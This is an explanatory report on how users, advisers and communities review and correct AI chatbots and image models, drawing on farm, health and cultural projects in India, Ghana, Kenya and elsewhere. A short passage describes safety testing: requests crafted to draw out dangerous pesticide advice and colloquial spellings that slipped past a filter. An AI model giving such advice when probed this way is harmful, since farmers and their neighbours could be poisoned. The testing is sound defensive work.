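# How Users, Advisers and Communities Review and Correct AI Systems

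## What is participatory review of an AI system?

In participatory review, people judge an AI system's outputs and help correct them. These people may use the system themselves, use it to advise others, or be affected by it. Most of the systems covered here are chatbots that run on large language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of writing. Much of the evidence comes from farming, health and cultural projects, many of them in South Asia, Africa and China.

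An invented exchange about a real pesticide ban shows who takes part in participatory review. In September 2025, a farmer near Moradabad, in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, finds planthoppers on a field of basmati rice and asks a chatbot what to spray. The chatbot suggests buprofezin, a common insecticide for them. A local agronomist reads the answer and strikes out the product because the state has just banned buprofezin and ten other pesticides on basmati. According to Counterview's *UP’s 60-day ban on 11 Basmati pesticides welcomed, NGO demands permanent prohibition* (2025), the order covered 30 basmati-growing districts, so the same answer would not have broken it elsewhere in the state.

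The farmer is the *end user*, the person who asks the system a question and acts on its answer. The agronomist is an *adviser*, someone whose job is to guide end users and who checks the AI's answers. Other advisers include nurses, teachers and agricultural extension officers, who bring farming advice to growers. The *developer* is the company or institute that builds and runs the chatbot. The *affected community* also includes people who never typed a question, such as neighbours who share the farmer's water or an exporter whose shipment is returned.

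The agronomist made a *correction*, which is a changed answer, an added fact, a rating or a preference that a reviewer means to alter later outputs. A *human in the loop* is the engineering term for a person who checks, changes or approves AI outputs as part of normal operation. That person can be the developer's own employee, so a human in the loop does not by itself make a review participatory. Many farmers use AI advice that no one has checked or corrected. TechRadar's *Farmer ends up killing 25 acres of his crops after trusting AI*, from August 2026, describes a 67-year-old in Chuzhou, China, who followed a chatbot's advice on weeds and pests without checking it and lost nearly 25 acres of sesame seedlings.

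### What each of them can see

Some faults are visible only to the end user. Pethe (2026), in *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*, imagines a Kenyan farmer whose app correctly identifies fall armyworm in her maize and recommends a chemical spray she cannot afford. An agronomist who read that exchange might find nothing wrong with it.

Advisers know what the rules permit and what the shops stock. In *Pezego-HITL*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested a system in Ghana in which extension officers check AI-written pest advice before it reaches farmers. During training workshops, the officers reviewed 135 reports and left the substance of 116 unchanged. In 16 of the other 19, they changed the choice of pesticide or the dose, for instance by adding a brand name sold in the region or giving the dilution in millilitres per knapsack sprayer. The acceptance rate should be read with some caution because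 the study used the officers' verdicts as the standard of correctness, so any error they missed counted as a good answer. Advisers are also scarce. Pethe puts the ratio at about one public extension agent to 1,150 farmers in India and one to 5,000 in Kenya.

A developer sees few farmers' fields but can review many exchanges with the system. In *KrishokTech*, Reza, Maria and colleagues (2026) built a Bengali advisory system for farmers in Bangladesh and tested its search step with 400 deliberately awkward questions. For 146 of them, the search returned at least one passage about the wrong crop. A farmer who gets one answer at a time is unlikely to notice this pattern, and an officer who reads a few dozen answers might miss it too.

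The community's view is the hardest to collect, because the harm builds up across many fields and doesn't show in any single exchange. The farmer, for example, asked only about planthoppers. The Pesticide Action Network India, a campaigning non-profit, welcomed the Uttar Pradesh order partly because of this wider harm. The group classes ten of the eleven chemicals as highly hazardous by international standards and, as Counterview reports, points to damage to bees, birds, earthworms and aquatic life.

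### Why general models lack local knowledge

*Local knowledge* is knowledge tied to a place or community, such as planting dates, dialect words, approved products, customs and taboos. General models have too little of it for several reasons, which do not all have the same remedy.

One is sparse data. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) traces the stereotyping and erasure of non-Western cultures largely to training on internet text that is mostly English. Even where a language has plenty of text, it may be the wrong kind. Bangladeshi farmers often type Bengali in Latin letters and use colloquial words that agricultural manuals don't, so the herbicide paraquat appears as "parakwat". Reza and colleagues wrote 85 risky requests in this style and passed them through a filter that covered only formal English and Bengali script. The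 filter caught one request, but it caught all 85 after they added a step that converts such spellings to standard terms. Because the filter uses fixed rules rather than a language model, the test measures how much farmers' writing differs from the manuals', not how a large model would interpret the same words.

Other knowledge has never been written down in any language. *Two forms of critical AI literacy and why they matter*, a May 2026 post by Chigozie-Okwum, Jauhar and Jones-Garcia, gives the example of what growers in a particular place count as a "healthy" crop, or how they grade the severity of a pest. Developers can ask people directly, though this also leaves gaps. Van Liemt and colleagues, who work at Google, surveyed 5,629 people in 13 countries and had them pick the three social identities that matter most to their culture. In Nigeria, 70% of respondents chose ethnicity or tribe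 and 13% chose education, compared with 12% and 60% in Italy. So the meaning of "culture" varies by country. But the Nigerian respondents all answered in English and were under 35, which leaves out many of the people developers would want to ask about tradition.

Rules also vary by district and by date. Fanuel, Mahmoud and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgriRegion* that advice can be scientifically sound in one region and disastrous in another because soil, climate and regulations differ. Choubey (2026) reported the national ban on 28 September 2026 in *India bans Paraquat Dichloride, one of the world’s most toxic herbicides*, and every model whose training data ended earlier was out of date about the ban.

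A chatbot that can search the web will find many published rules, which weakens the argument from missing data but does not defeat it. The Uttar Pradesh order is a fair test because press reports disagreed about when the ban ended. Counterview gave a term of 60 days for an order issued on 17 August 2025, while The Tribune's *UP government bans the use of 11 pesticides damaging India's rice quality* (2025) gave three months from 1 August. On 20 October, a farmer relying on Counterview would have thought the ban was over, when The Tribune's dates had it still in force. The Tribune report also quotes Rajendra Kumar, an agriculture protection officer in Moradabad, who says the pesticides were banned because residues stay in the rice after husking and many countries send it back. Someone in his office could have settled the end date with a phone call.

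### Ways to change a system's behaviour

If the developer accepts the agronomist's correction, the quickest fix is to tell the model never to recommend these eleven chemicals for basmati in these districts, by adding that instruction to the *prompt*, the text sent to the model with each question. This takes effect at once, but models don't always follow instructions. Reza and colleagues took a small model that can run locally and sent it 280 requests designed to draw out dangerous advice. Replacing a neutral prompt with one containing safety instructions cut the number of requests that succeeded from 147 to 30. The team therefore also placed fixed rules outside the model, and these would have stopped 17 of the 30 before the model generated any text.

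The developer could instead leave the model unchanged and put the ban notice into a *knowledge base*, a store of approved texts that the system searches before answering. The system adds passages that match the question to the prompt, and the model drafts its answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. KrishokTech's store holds about 2,100 passages from Bangladeshi research institutes and the extension department, and its maintainers can replace a passage without retraining anything. Fanuel and colleagues restrict their store to material from verified local extension services and filter the search by location. This approach suits a temporary ban because the developer can add the notice when the order starts and remove it when the order lapses.

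How much a knowledge base helps depends on its form. On 1,240 simulated pest reports from Ghana, Li and colleagues measured how often the advice met every local rule they tested:

| Set-up | Advice that met all the rules |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 62% |
| Model with a search over documents | 71% |
| Model with queries to a structured pesticide database | 83% |
| Full system, with automatic checks and reuse of answers that officers had approved | 94% |

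Moving from documents to a database makes sense because a text search finds passages that resemble the question, while a database can show whether an ingredient is registered for a given crop at a given stage of growth. The figures should be read with some caution because the model tested was small and another language model did the scoring. A stronger model might start well above 62%. On the 135 workshop reports, the scoring model flagged 16 of the 19 that the officers had changed.

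The remaining methods change the model itself. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, such as farmers' questions paired with answers that agronomists have approved. It changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning is useful for teaching a model things that do not fit into a passage, such as a dialect or how an officer talks to growers. It is a poor way to add a 60-day ban, because a maintainer cannot simply delete the ban from the weights when it expires.

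*Preference data* are records of which of two answers a person judged better. Developers use them to train a model towards the kind of answer people choose, which helps when people recognise good advice more easily than they can write it. Turning a correction into either sort of training data takes work, and a preference in particular leaves out much of the correction. A farmer may pick the answer without buprofezin because of the ban, the price or the smell, but only the choice is recorded. Van Liemt and colleagues object that current methods often reduce cultural questions to such two-way choices, with little support from social science.

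### From the shop floor to participatory AI

The idea that users should shape the technology they work with, now called participatory design, dates from 1970s Scandinavia. Trade unions there feared that computers would replace their members or strip the skill out of their jobs, and researchers began to work with them on alternatives. In an early project, researchers worked with the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers Union, and a later one, called Florence, gave nurses a say in hospital computing. Proponents of participatory design wanted the computer to be a tool that skilled workers controlled. They expected designers to learn the work from the people who did it, while those people learned what the technology could do.

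In *Participatory AI*, Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) apply this programme to AI. They want everyone affected by an AI system, including people who don't use it, to have a say at every stage, from the first idea through training to the changes made after release. Training one of the large general models that other systems are built on can cost more than a billion dollars, a barrier no community process will overcome, so they concentrate on systems adapted for a particular field or community. They also report earlier findings that most participation in AI projects happens after developers have made the main technical decisions. As evidence that participation can work on a larger scale, they cite a project in which contributors, many without formal training, helped build machine translation for over 30 African languages.

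The parallel with the 1970s is imperfect. Scandinavian workers had strong unions and legal protections, and they negotiated directly with their employers. The farmer in Moradabad has no such standing with the developer of a chatbot. The kind of say a project gives people therefore matters a great deal.

### Degrees of participation

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, writing about city planning, described citizen participation as a ladder with eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. According to Elmqvist and colleagues, Corbett and colleagues applied the ladder to research on participatory AI in 2023 and found that most projects informed or consulted people and few shared control with them.

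People are *consulted* when they answer the developer's questions. Chigozie-Okwum and colleagues imagine a company that adds an existing model to a farming app and asks growers how they would phrase a question, which replies would confuse them and when they would rather phone a person. The growers may influence the design a good deal, but the designers decide how to use their answers.

*Reviewing outputs* goes further, because the reviewer judges what the system produced. The Ghanaian officers can overrule any draft that comes before them, but their power covers only that answer. The rules the system checks its drafts against come from regional pesticide databases. Reviewers also need some understanding of the tool, such as knowing that a general model did not learn from data about local farms and that its wrong answers can sound as confident as its right ones.

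*Co-design* means shaping a system together with its future users and other affected people, before and during its use. In a second imagined project, Chigozie-Okwum and colleagues describe a company that builds a chatbot from local soil records, climate patterns and farmers' experience. Farmers help decide which categories the data should use, what counts as good performance and in which situations nobody should trust the model. They therefore help define what "accurate" means, rather than only marking answers as inaccurate.

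Even co-designers may lack *the power to decide*. A growers' association in Moradabad would have that power if it could reject a new version of the chatbot or order the chatbot to stop giving advice on basmati. Critics use the phrase "participation washing" for projects that take people's time and knowledge, advertise their involvement and give them no more power than before. A higher degree of participation is not always more useful, since an officer who has no vote but catches a wrong dose may prevent more harm than someone on a design panel.

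### Review and paid data labelling

AI companies also pay large numbers of people to rate answers. These labellers apply criteria that the developer has written, so their work differs from participatory review, although the two can look similar. *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications* (2026), a framework for adapting the model Qwen3-8B to farming, includes a rubric of this type, on which experts score answers from 1 to 5. The experts also score whether the advice is clear, practicable and understandable to farmers, rather than farmers judging this themselves.

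Such scoring is quick and makes different models comparable. Participatory review differs in that its reviewers have a stake in the outcome and can dispute the criteria. A labeller can give the armyworm answer a low score, but the Kenyan farmer, if asked, could tell the developer that the rubric needs a line for price. Both kinds of reviewer may be paid, since a farmer who gives up an afternoon to check answers has a good claim to payment too. Both can also produce the same record, such as "answer B is better."

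## How do advisers check AI answers in services people already use?

An adviser can check an AI answer before the user reads it, hours later, or only when the question looks risky. Most of the evidence comes from three services that differ in when advisers check answers. CataractBot answers eye-surgery patients in India, PROMPTS answers pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya and three other African countries, and Pezego-HITL, described in the previous section, gives pest advice in Ghana.

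| Design | Who checks, and when | What the user sees meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer checked, after sending (CataractBot) | The patient's surgeon or a hospital coordinator, usually within hours | The AI's answer, marked as unverified |
| Only risky or uncertain answers checked (PROMPTS) | Nurses and help-desk staff, when software flags a message | For routine questions, an AI answer that nobody has checked. For flagged ones, nothing until a person replies |
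| Nothing sent before approval (Pezego-HITL) | An extension officer from the farmer's area, before delivery | No advice yet |

The designs fail in different ways. A patient using CataractBot may act on a wrong answer before the doctor has opened the message. A mother may describe an emergency that the PROMPTS software classes as routine, and a Ghanaian farmer may lose part of a crop while waiting for an officer.

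### CataractBot, from question to knowledge base

Microsoft Research and Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore built CataractBot, a WhatsApp chatbot for people awaiting cataract surgery and the attendants, often their adult children, who accompany them. Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) explain in *CataractBot* that the hospital's doctors see about 50 patients and perform about ten operations a day, and that nobody can reach them for hours while they operate. Patients who can't get an answer ask friends or look online, where they may find wrong information. The designers therefore made the chatbot answer straight away from the hospital's own material and send a doctor's verdict later, when the doctor was free.

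*Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment...* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps and illustrates them with examples, including a question about whether the patient may eat oily food.

1. The user types the question, speaks it or taps a suggested one. Software sorts it as medical, logistical or small talk.
2. CataractBot searches a knowledge base that hospital staff have compiled and replies within about nine seconds, marking the answer as unverified. Here it advised the patient to keep to a regular diet. When the knowledge base holds nothing suitable, the reply is "I don't know".
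3. The operating doctor receives the question, the reply and the patient's demographic details, and has to say whether the answer is "accurate and complete". If the doctor presses Yes, the patient gets a notice that the answer is verified. If the doctor presses No, the patient gets a notice to wait for a correction. A third button passes the question to a patient coordinator, who checks logistical answers in the same way.
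4. After pressing No, the doctor types a correction in any shorthand. This one warned that oily food can cause "cough n strain on d eyes". The language model merges the correction with its first answer and sends the patient the result.
5. If the doctor has not responded within three hours, a second doctor receives the question too. After six hours both get a reminder, and three times a day they get a list of everything still outstanding.
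6. A senior cataract surgeon reads the verified questions and answers, decides which of them enter the knowledge base, and edits them where necessary. Only then can a correction change what other patients read.

The doctor never sees the merged reply in step 4. Sachdeva and colleagues checked 60 of these replies at random and found that the model had included the correction properly every time. That is reassuring, but with a sample of 60, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%.

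The senior surgeon approved 205 of the 290 answers reviewed and edited about half of the approved ones, mostly to add information. Some edits made an answer suitable for general use, for example by replacing one patient's date or a staff member's name.

### What 24 weeks of use showed

The main trial ran from December 2023 to May 2024. Hospital staff signed up 550 people, and 318 of them sent a total of 1,992 messages. Excluding small talk, five doctors and two coordinators had 1,797 answers to check. They marked 1,347 as accurate and complete and 319 as inaccurate or incomplete, and gave no verdict on the other 131. They wrote corrections for 301 answers, or 18.06% of those they judged.

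Outright errors made up a small part of this. Nearly half of the answers marked No were "I don't know", and the most common correction added information missing from the knowledge base. Sachdeva and colleagues found invented content in only five answers. In one, a patient typed "Reports?" and the bot replied that the surgical team already had the test reports.

The experts judged 65.60% of answers accurate and complete in the first four weeks and 84.62% in the last four. The researchers attribute this rise to the growing knowledge base. Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues also acknowledge in a later journal article, *Utility of an LLM-powered experts-in-the-loop chatbot...* (2025), that the study had no control group or baseline for comparison, which makes the cause of the rise uncertain.

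The knowledge base probably explains a good part of it. The share of "I don't know" replies fell by 7.84 percentage points over the study, which would make sense if the senior surgeon was filling gaps that patients kept running into. The remaining 11 points or so are harder to explain. Patients may have asked easier questions in the later months, or tapped more often on the suggested ones. Doctors may have become more willing to press Yes because they trusted the bot or were tired. Yes was also a loose verdict, since the experts gave it to 48 "I don't know" replies, according to the fuller table in the journal article.

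A cleaner test would run the same questions through the first and last versions of the knowledge base and have doctors mark the answers without knowing which version produced them. The rise shows that these experts objected to fewer answers over time, which is a benefit to them if they were still reading carefully. The rise can't show whether patients were better informed or safer than patients who phoned the hospital, or whether the staff saved time overall.

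### Unanswered questions and conflicting advice

Experts left logistical questions unresolved most often, at 25.14%, compared with 1.26% of medical questions. Most of the unresolved logistical questions came on the day before surgery, when patients and attendants wanted to know the next day's schedule. CataractBot had no access to the schedule because its designers had kept it away from patient records, fearing that a language model might leak personal details. One attendant asked when to come to the hospital and then tapped nine suggested questions, including one about the inpatient department's phone number.

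Sachdeva and colleagues attribute the neglect partly to incentives. A doctor who explains which foods to avoid may never have to explain it again, since the answer can go into the knowledge base, but a coordinator who looks up one patient's appointment saves no future work. The rush on the day before surgery seems an equally good explanation, and the figures can't distinguish between the two.

In 18 cases, an expert marked an answer wrong, which triggered the notice telling the patient to wait for a correction, but the expert never wrote one. In other cases, the expert asked for the patient's hospital number, but the bot couldn't follow a conversation over several turns, so patients who sent the number got another "I don't know".

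Doctors who checked CataractBot's answers sometimes disagreed, so patients could get different answers to the same question. The bot told patients they could take a head bath ten days after surgery. One operating doctor verified this answer, but another doctor corrected it to two weeks, and the senior surgeon added the correction to the knowledge base as well. Patients might then be told "10 days", "2 weeks" or "10-14 days", and doctors kept correcting whichever version they disagreed with. The senior surgeon also had preferences, and changed an operating doctor's advice on using a sewing machine from waiting a month to waiting about three weeks.

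The surgeon probably made each correction with care, but approved additions one at a time, without a clear view of what the knowledge base already contained on the same question. The researchers propose showing reviewers this existing material. They also suggest giving each doctor a separate part of the knowledge base, so that patients receive the advice of the surgeon who will operate on them.

CataractBot has grown since the trial. Microsoft Research's undated project page, *CataractBot*, reports more than 500 patients and attendants and says the code is open for others to use. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (Dennison, Jain and colleagues, 2026) puts the number at about 2,000 patients and lists Urdu as a sixth language. It also says that doctors review every message before the patient receives it, whereas in both reports on the trial, the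 unverified answer was sent immediately. The hospital may have tightened the procedure by mid-2025, when the interviews for the 2026 paper took place, or the paper's description may be imprecise. The order makes a large difference to patients, because the experts in the trial took an average of 160 minutes to give a verdict.

### How PROMPTS decides which messages a nurse reads

PROMPTS began by accident when pregnant women in Kenya replied with questions to appointment reminders texted by Jacaranda Health, which runs the service. According to NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026), nurses answered the questions one by one when there were fewer than 100 a day, but there are now about 15,000 a day. The service uses plain text messages, so women don't need a smartphone or data plan.

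Jacaranda starts by checking each question before the chatbot answers it. Its staff labelled roughly 100,000 help desk messages by hand and used them to train a classifier, a small model that sorts incoming messages by topic and gives each an emergency-risk score. They built their own because ready-made classifiers failed on messages that mix English with local languages, as the women's often do. The classifier flags about 7% of messages as potentially urgent. These skip the chatbot and go to a separate queue, where a nurse can read the woman's earlier questions and phone her.

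Accounts differ somewhat on the share of questions the AI handles. Dennison and colleagues write that the language model answers non-medical questions and people answer medical ones, but also that the AI handles about 80% of nearly 12,000 questions a day. The Rockefeller Foundation gives a figure of about 70% on an undated page about its grantees. Either share is high for a pregnancy line, so many everyday health questions, such as whether avocados are safe, presumably count as non-medical. Before the AI's answer is sent, another language model compares it with the question and can block it.

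Jacaranda reviews new languages more strictly. When Dennison and colleagues did their interviews, answers in Swahili went straight to the women, while a help-desk worker read every answer in Hausa first. This review was to continue until feedback gave the developers enough confidence in the Hausa model. Confidence is a less precise criterion than a fixed error rate, but the caution is well founded. One developer in the study explained that the safeguards built into language models can fail outside the main languages, particularly on subjects such as suicide, which people often describe in metaphors.

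By September 2026, public clinics in 24 Kenyan counties were using PROMPTS. Jacaranda had also taken it to parts of Ghana, Nigeria and Tanzania, with versions in Twi and Hausa. NPR reports an estimated 700,000 users a year. A team of 18 nurses monitors the service around the clock, answers questions and audits the quality of replies.

Javaid Iqbal Sofi, an AI policy researcher at Virginia Tech, asked NPR what happens when a woman describes something urgent and the system treats it as routine, and whether anyone would notice and how quickly. The 7% figure doesn't answer this, because it is compatible with very few missed emergencies or a great many. The nurses' audits could measure how many are missed if nurses read a random sample of the messages the classifier had passed as routine and counted the emergencies among them. An audit may still come too late for the woman whose message was misclassified.

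### What officers changed in Ghana

In the Pezego-HITL app, a farmer photographs the pest and assigns the report to an extension officer. After the officer approves or edits the AI's draft, the farmer gets a notification and can press a button to phone the officer. Li and colleagues surveyed 36 farmers who had tried the app, and the farmers strongly agreed that an officer's check made them trust the advice more.

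In the training workshops, officers reworded 14 of the 116 drafts whose substance they accepted. In the 19 whose substance they changed, they replaced or added 38% of the words on average. Besides the changes to pesticides and doses, they added safety instructions to nine of the 19 drafts, telling farmers, for example, to wear protective clothing, stay out of a sprayed field for a time and keep the chemical away from water. They also added practical field advice to nine, such as walking the plot in a "Z" pattern when looking for pests. Much of the added text explained how to carry out the advice, and officers often kept the draft's main recommendation.

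How long a farmer would wait on an ordinary working day is unknown. Li and colleagues report that 95% of simulated requests took no more than 12.9 seconds, but that figure covers only the software. The officers in the workshops had set time aside to review. In normal work, the 30 officers in the pilot support an average of about 1,481 farmers each, and before the app more than 85% of the officers needed hours or days to give a recommendation. Both officers and farmers named poor mobile coverage as the main obstacle, and with this design a lost connection on either side delays the advice.

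To save time, the system stores approved answers and reuses them when the crop, pest and growth stage match exactly and the location and description are similar enough. In the simulation, 739 of 1,240 reports met these conditions. Li and colleagues write that reused answers go out immediately, but also that officers validate all drafts, so it is unclear whether an officer sees a reused answer. If no officer does, the farmer is relying on an officer's approval of an earlier case. That officer may have approved an answer recommending a product months before the authorities banned it, and someone would then have to find and delete the stored answer.

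### Eight deployments compared

Dennison and colleagues looked for patterns across eight such projects, including CataractBot and PROMPTS. The projects covered seven countries and 18 languages, and ranged in size from a veterinary chatbot with under 500 users to PROMPTS, which then served about 350,000 women. All were free to use, run by non-profit institutions, and had active users in health, farming, education or law. The team interviewed ten developers and seven domain experts in June and July 2025, read what the projects had published, and sent each project a seven-to-nine-page summary to correct.

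The study is a good source on how such teams work, but a weaker one on how well their systems serve people, because the researchers interviewed no patients, farmers or pupils. Two of the four authors had helped build three of the systems, though neither took part in the interviews.

Their main finding is that people's work mattered more to safe and effective results than technical expertise alone. Domain experts chose the documents for the knowledge bases, read logs, and caught mistakes that developers would have missed. For instance, experts on the veterinary chatbot noticed that questions in Tamil about lambs returned treatments for goats, because the word for sheep contains the word for goat.

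The amount of checking depended on how serious an error would be. One project, which researchers gave the pseudonym LegalTranslateAI, translates court judgments. Court translators correct every AI draft, and a judicial authority must approve it before release. Even then, the translation carries a notice that it has no legal standing. Shiksha Copilot drafts lesson plans for Indian schools. A group of teachers first corrects the plans and aligns them with the state curriculum, and classroom teachers then adapt them to their own pupils.

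All this attention went to accuracy and obvious dangers. Dennison and colleagues found that subtler harms, including bias related to culture, caste or identity, "received no attention" because the teams were short of time and resources. Nobody had measured this bias, so we don't know whether the systems were biased. The finding itself is fairly credible, because developers have little reason to invent such an omission.

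More reviewers of the same kind would not necessarily fix this. A CataractBot doctor judges whether one answer is accurate and complete, and an answer can be both even if people in another group get less helpful ones. CataractBot removes names and other identifying details before sending a question to the language model, but it keeps age and gender so that the reply can suit the patient. To find out whether women get vaguer or more timid advice than men, someone would have to send the same questions with only the gender changed and compare the replies. Sachdeva and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of questions men and women asked, but that finding concerns access to the service rather than the quality of its answers.

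### Workload and the limits of scale

Checking an AI draft is faster than writing an answer, but saves hardly any time when the draft needs changes. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) timed nine Sankara eye doctors on 144 questions that patients had asked CataractBot. The doctors took an average of 52.0 seconds to write an answer from scratch and 27.9 seconds to review an AI draft and edit it if they chose. They edited only 34 of the 144 drafts, and spent 50.2 seconds on each of those, about as long as writing. Almost all of the saving therefore came from the drafts they left unchanged, which took roughly 21 seconds each and included some that they mildly disagreed with. When the doctors instead told the AI what to change, each answer they revised took 85.3 seconds.

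At these speeds, each of the four operating doctors in the CataractBot trial had about six minutes of checking a week, since the 1,268 medical questions over 24 weeks come to about 13 per doctor per week. Yet 51.74% of medical questions were still waiting after three hours and went to a second doctor. The delay depended much more on when a surgeon could look at a phone than on how long the checking took. A second reviewer with different working hours would probably help more than a faster editing screen.

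If the PROMPTS nurses read all 15,000 daily messages at the pace of the eye doctors, they would need about 116 hours a day, or between 14 and 15 eight-hour shifts without a break. Eighteen nurses working five days a week can fill only about 13 shifts a day, and they also have to phone women. The estimate is rough, since text messages are shorter than answers about surgery, but it shows why Jacaranda sorts messages by risk. Even with this sorting, a PROMPTS support worker in Nairobi, profiled by the Canadian development funder IDRC, goes through hundreds of messages a day, with the women's names and contact details hidden from her. NPR notes that keeping so many people involved improves accuracy but also raises the cost.

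When a service expands to a new place, reviewers may have to repeat work they had already finished. In every state that adopts Shiksha Copilot, teachers have to review about 4,800 lesson plans (about 800 for each of six grades), and review them again whenever the curriculum changes. An education expert on the project told Dennison and colleagues that this workload threatens its long-term survival. Similarly, when PROMPTS adds a language, help-desk staff must go back to reading every answer.

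Better models should reduce some of this work. CataractBot ran on GPT-4 during the trial, and much stronger models have appeared since. But many of the corrections to its answers added information that only the hospital had or a preference of one surgeon, and a stronger model would still need to get these from the staff.

It also matters whether the checking fits into work that people already do. Sankara's doctors were used to answering patients in WhatsApp groups, so CataractBot took over part of an existing task. ASHABot, a similar chatbot for community health workers in India, gave local experts a new task on top of their jobs, and their answers often arrived after the health worker had looked elsewhere or the patient had gone home.

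## How can users and communities judge AI outputs by their own standards?

The doctors who checked CataractBot's answers had to judge whether each one was "accurate and complete", a standard that the chatbot's designers had set. In the projects described here, the people who use an AI system, or whose lives it depicts, help set the standard. Most of these projects involve image models, which turn a written prompt into a picture.

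### From a resident's remark to a score

In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) worked with 27 people from three communities: ten blind or low-vision people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Each community discussed pictures of two objects that matter to it. The UK group discussed the guide cane and the braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille. The Tamil group discussed a drum called the mridangam and a board game, pallanguzhi, and the Keralan group discussed the kasavu saree and the chundan vallam, a long racing boat. In online workshops, participants said whether each picture could be shown to the public and why. They then listed what a proper picture of the object must contain. Blind participants worked from written descriptions, usually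 with a sighted partner.

Participants from Tamil Nadu said that the leather straps along the mridangam's body are essential for tuning it. The researchers separated the visible straps from their purpose, tuning, and wrote a yes-or-no criterion for judges. It requires leather straps to run lengthwise along the body and connect the two drumheads under high tension. The researcher who had run the workshops then checked 50 new pictures of mridangams, ten from each of five image models, and found proper straps in 16.

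A picture counts as appropriate only if it meets all nine mridangam criteria, and five of the 50 did. The rubric also shows why the rest failed, which is more useful to a developer than a low overall score. Four of the five models never drew the black disc in the middle of the drumhead, which shapes its tone. The fifth, GPT-Image-1, failed mostly by adding decorative patterns to the drum's body.

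The all-or-nothing rule may be stricter than the residents were. Of the 16 saree pictures used in the Kerala workshops, most participants would have accepted eight, at least with improvements, but only five pass the rubric. Across all the workshop pictures, the rubrics agreed with the majority more than 80% of the time. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that this test favours the rubrics, because they wrote them from those same judgements. Participants also disagreed with one another on a third of the pictures, so the researchers left out contested features, such as red tape on a guide cane.

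### How well an automated judge applies the rubric

Checking pictures by hand takes time, so the researchers gave the same rubrics to GPT-4o, a language model that can also read images, and compared its verdicts with the human ones. The last column of the table, added here for comparison, shows the agreement with the human verdicts that a judge would reach by rejecting every picture.

| Object | Human judge: appropriate | GPT-4o: appropriate | Agreement | Agreement if every picture is rejected |
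|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan vallam | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

GPT-4o's agreement was 78% to 88%, but only on the guide cane did it beat a judge that rejects every picture. Such a judge can score well because most of the pictures were bad. GPT-4o did pick out good pictures better than chance, which a judge that rejects everything can't do. Still, in a typical run it approved ten or eleven pictures of mridangams, about seven of them wrongly.

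GPT-4o's errors on straps came mostly from failing to identify those that were missing or wrong. It reported proper straps in 88% of the pictures, compared with the researcher's 32%, and the two agreed on only 39%. GPT-4o nearly always agreed when the researcher saw proper straps, but it identified missing or incorrect ones only 14% of the time. It was also poor at telling whether braille dots formed valid cells. One of its best results was 98% agreement with the researcher on whether a guide cane had white sections, but every cane in the set had them, so this result doesn't show whether GPT-4o could identify a cane without them.

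Some of the trouble comes from the wording of the rubrics. A colleague who had not attended the workshops applied them to the same pictures and agreed with the first researcher on only 64% of the guide canes, less often than GPT-4o did, partly because the colleague took white "sections" to mean at least two. For each of the other five objects, the colleague agreed with the researcher on 88% to 100% of pictures, more often than GPT-4o did. Clearer wording would probably help both people and models. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a current one might well detect missing straps. The researchers have already labelled 300 pictures, so repeating the test with a newer judge would take little work.

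### Training a scorer on a community's ratings

A rubric works only if people can put their standard into words. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes a model that instead learns the standard from ratings. Three disability organisations took part: one in Kenya for people with vision impairments, one in Kenya for people of short stature, and one in the United States for people with dwarfism. Each first collected 400 real photographs that showed its members as they wished to be seen, with a description of what mattered in each. For the organisation for people with vision impairments, the work began with a workshop for 16 people and continued with visits to schools, where more than 50 people helped to produce and review the photographs.

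One person from each organisation, the community lead, then rated AI-generated pictures from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). The researchers aimed for 300 ratings per community, though one organisation supplied fewer. They had considered asking which of two pictures was better, but the leads often found it impossible to choose. For example, one picture might make a disabled adult look like a child while the other left out the disability, and both were bad. The researchers used the ratings to fine-tune a small model for each community, called a Community Scorer.

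They tested the scorers on 90 to 120 new pictures per community, rated by the same leads. Their main measure was weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It is 1 when two sets of ratings match perfectly and about 0 when they match no better than chance. The scorers reached 0.24 for the Kenyan organisation for vision impairment, 0.46 for the Kenyan organisation for short stature and 0.44 for the American one. Without the training, the same model scored close to zero, so training on a few hundred ratings clearly improved its agreement with the leads.

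Even the lead's ratings can change over time. When the lead for vision impairment re-rated some pictures six months later, the two sets of ratings agreed at only 0.54. In several cases the lead had become stricter after noticing a blindfold or an implausible guide dog. The researchers interpret this as a more refined judgement. If they are right, the scorer learned partly from ratings that the lead would no longer give.

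The Community Scorers' advantage over existing tools is also less certain than the paper's summary suggests. The best off-the-shelf measure, LLaVAScore, rates how well a picture matches its prompt. In all three communities, the Community Scorers' rankings were closer to the leads' rankings than LLaVAScore's were, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correcting for the three comparisons. The advantage is probably real because it appeared in every community, but its size is hard to judge from so few pictures.

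The scorers were more useful as a filter. When the researchers kept only pictures that a scorer rated 4 or 5, between 20% and 50% of the bad pictures got through, compared with at least 95% for the untrained model. The filter also removed 10% to 31% of the good ones. The researchers had removed the most offensive pictures beforehand to spare the leads, so the scorers may miss the worst cases.

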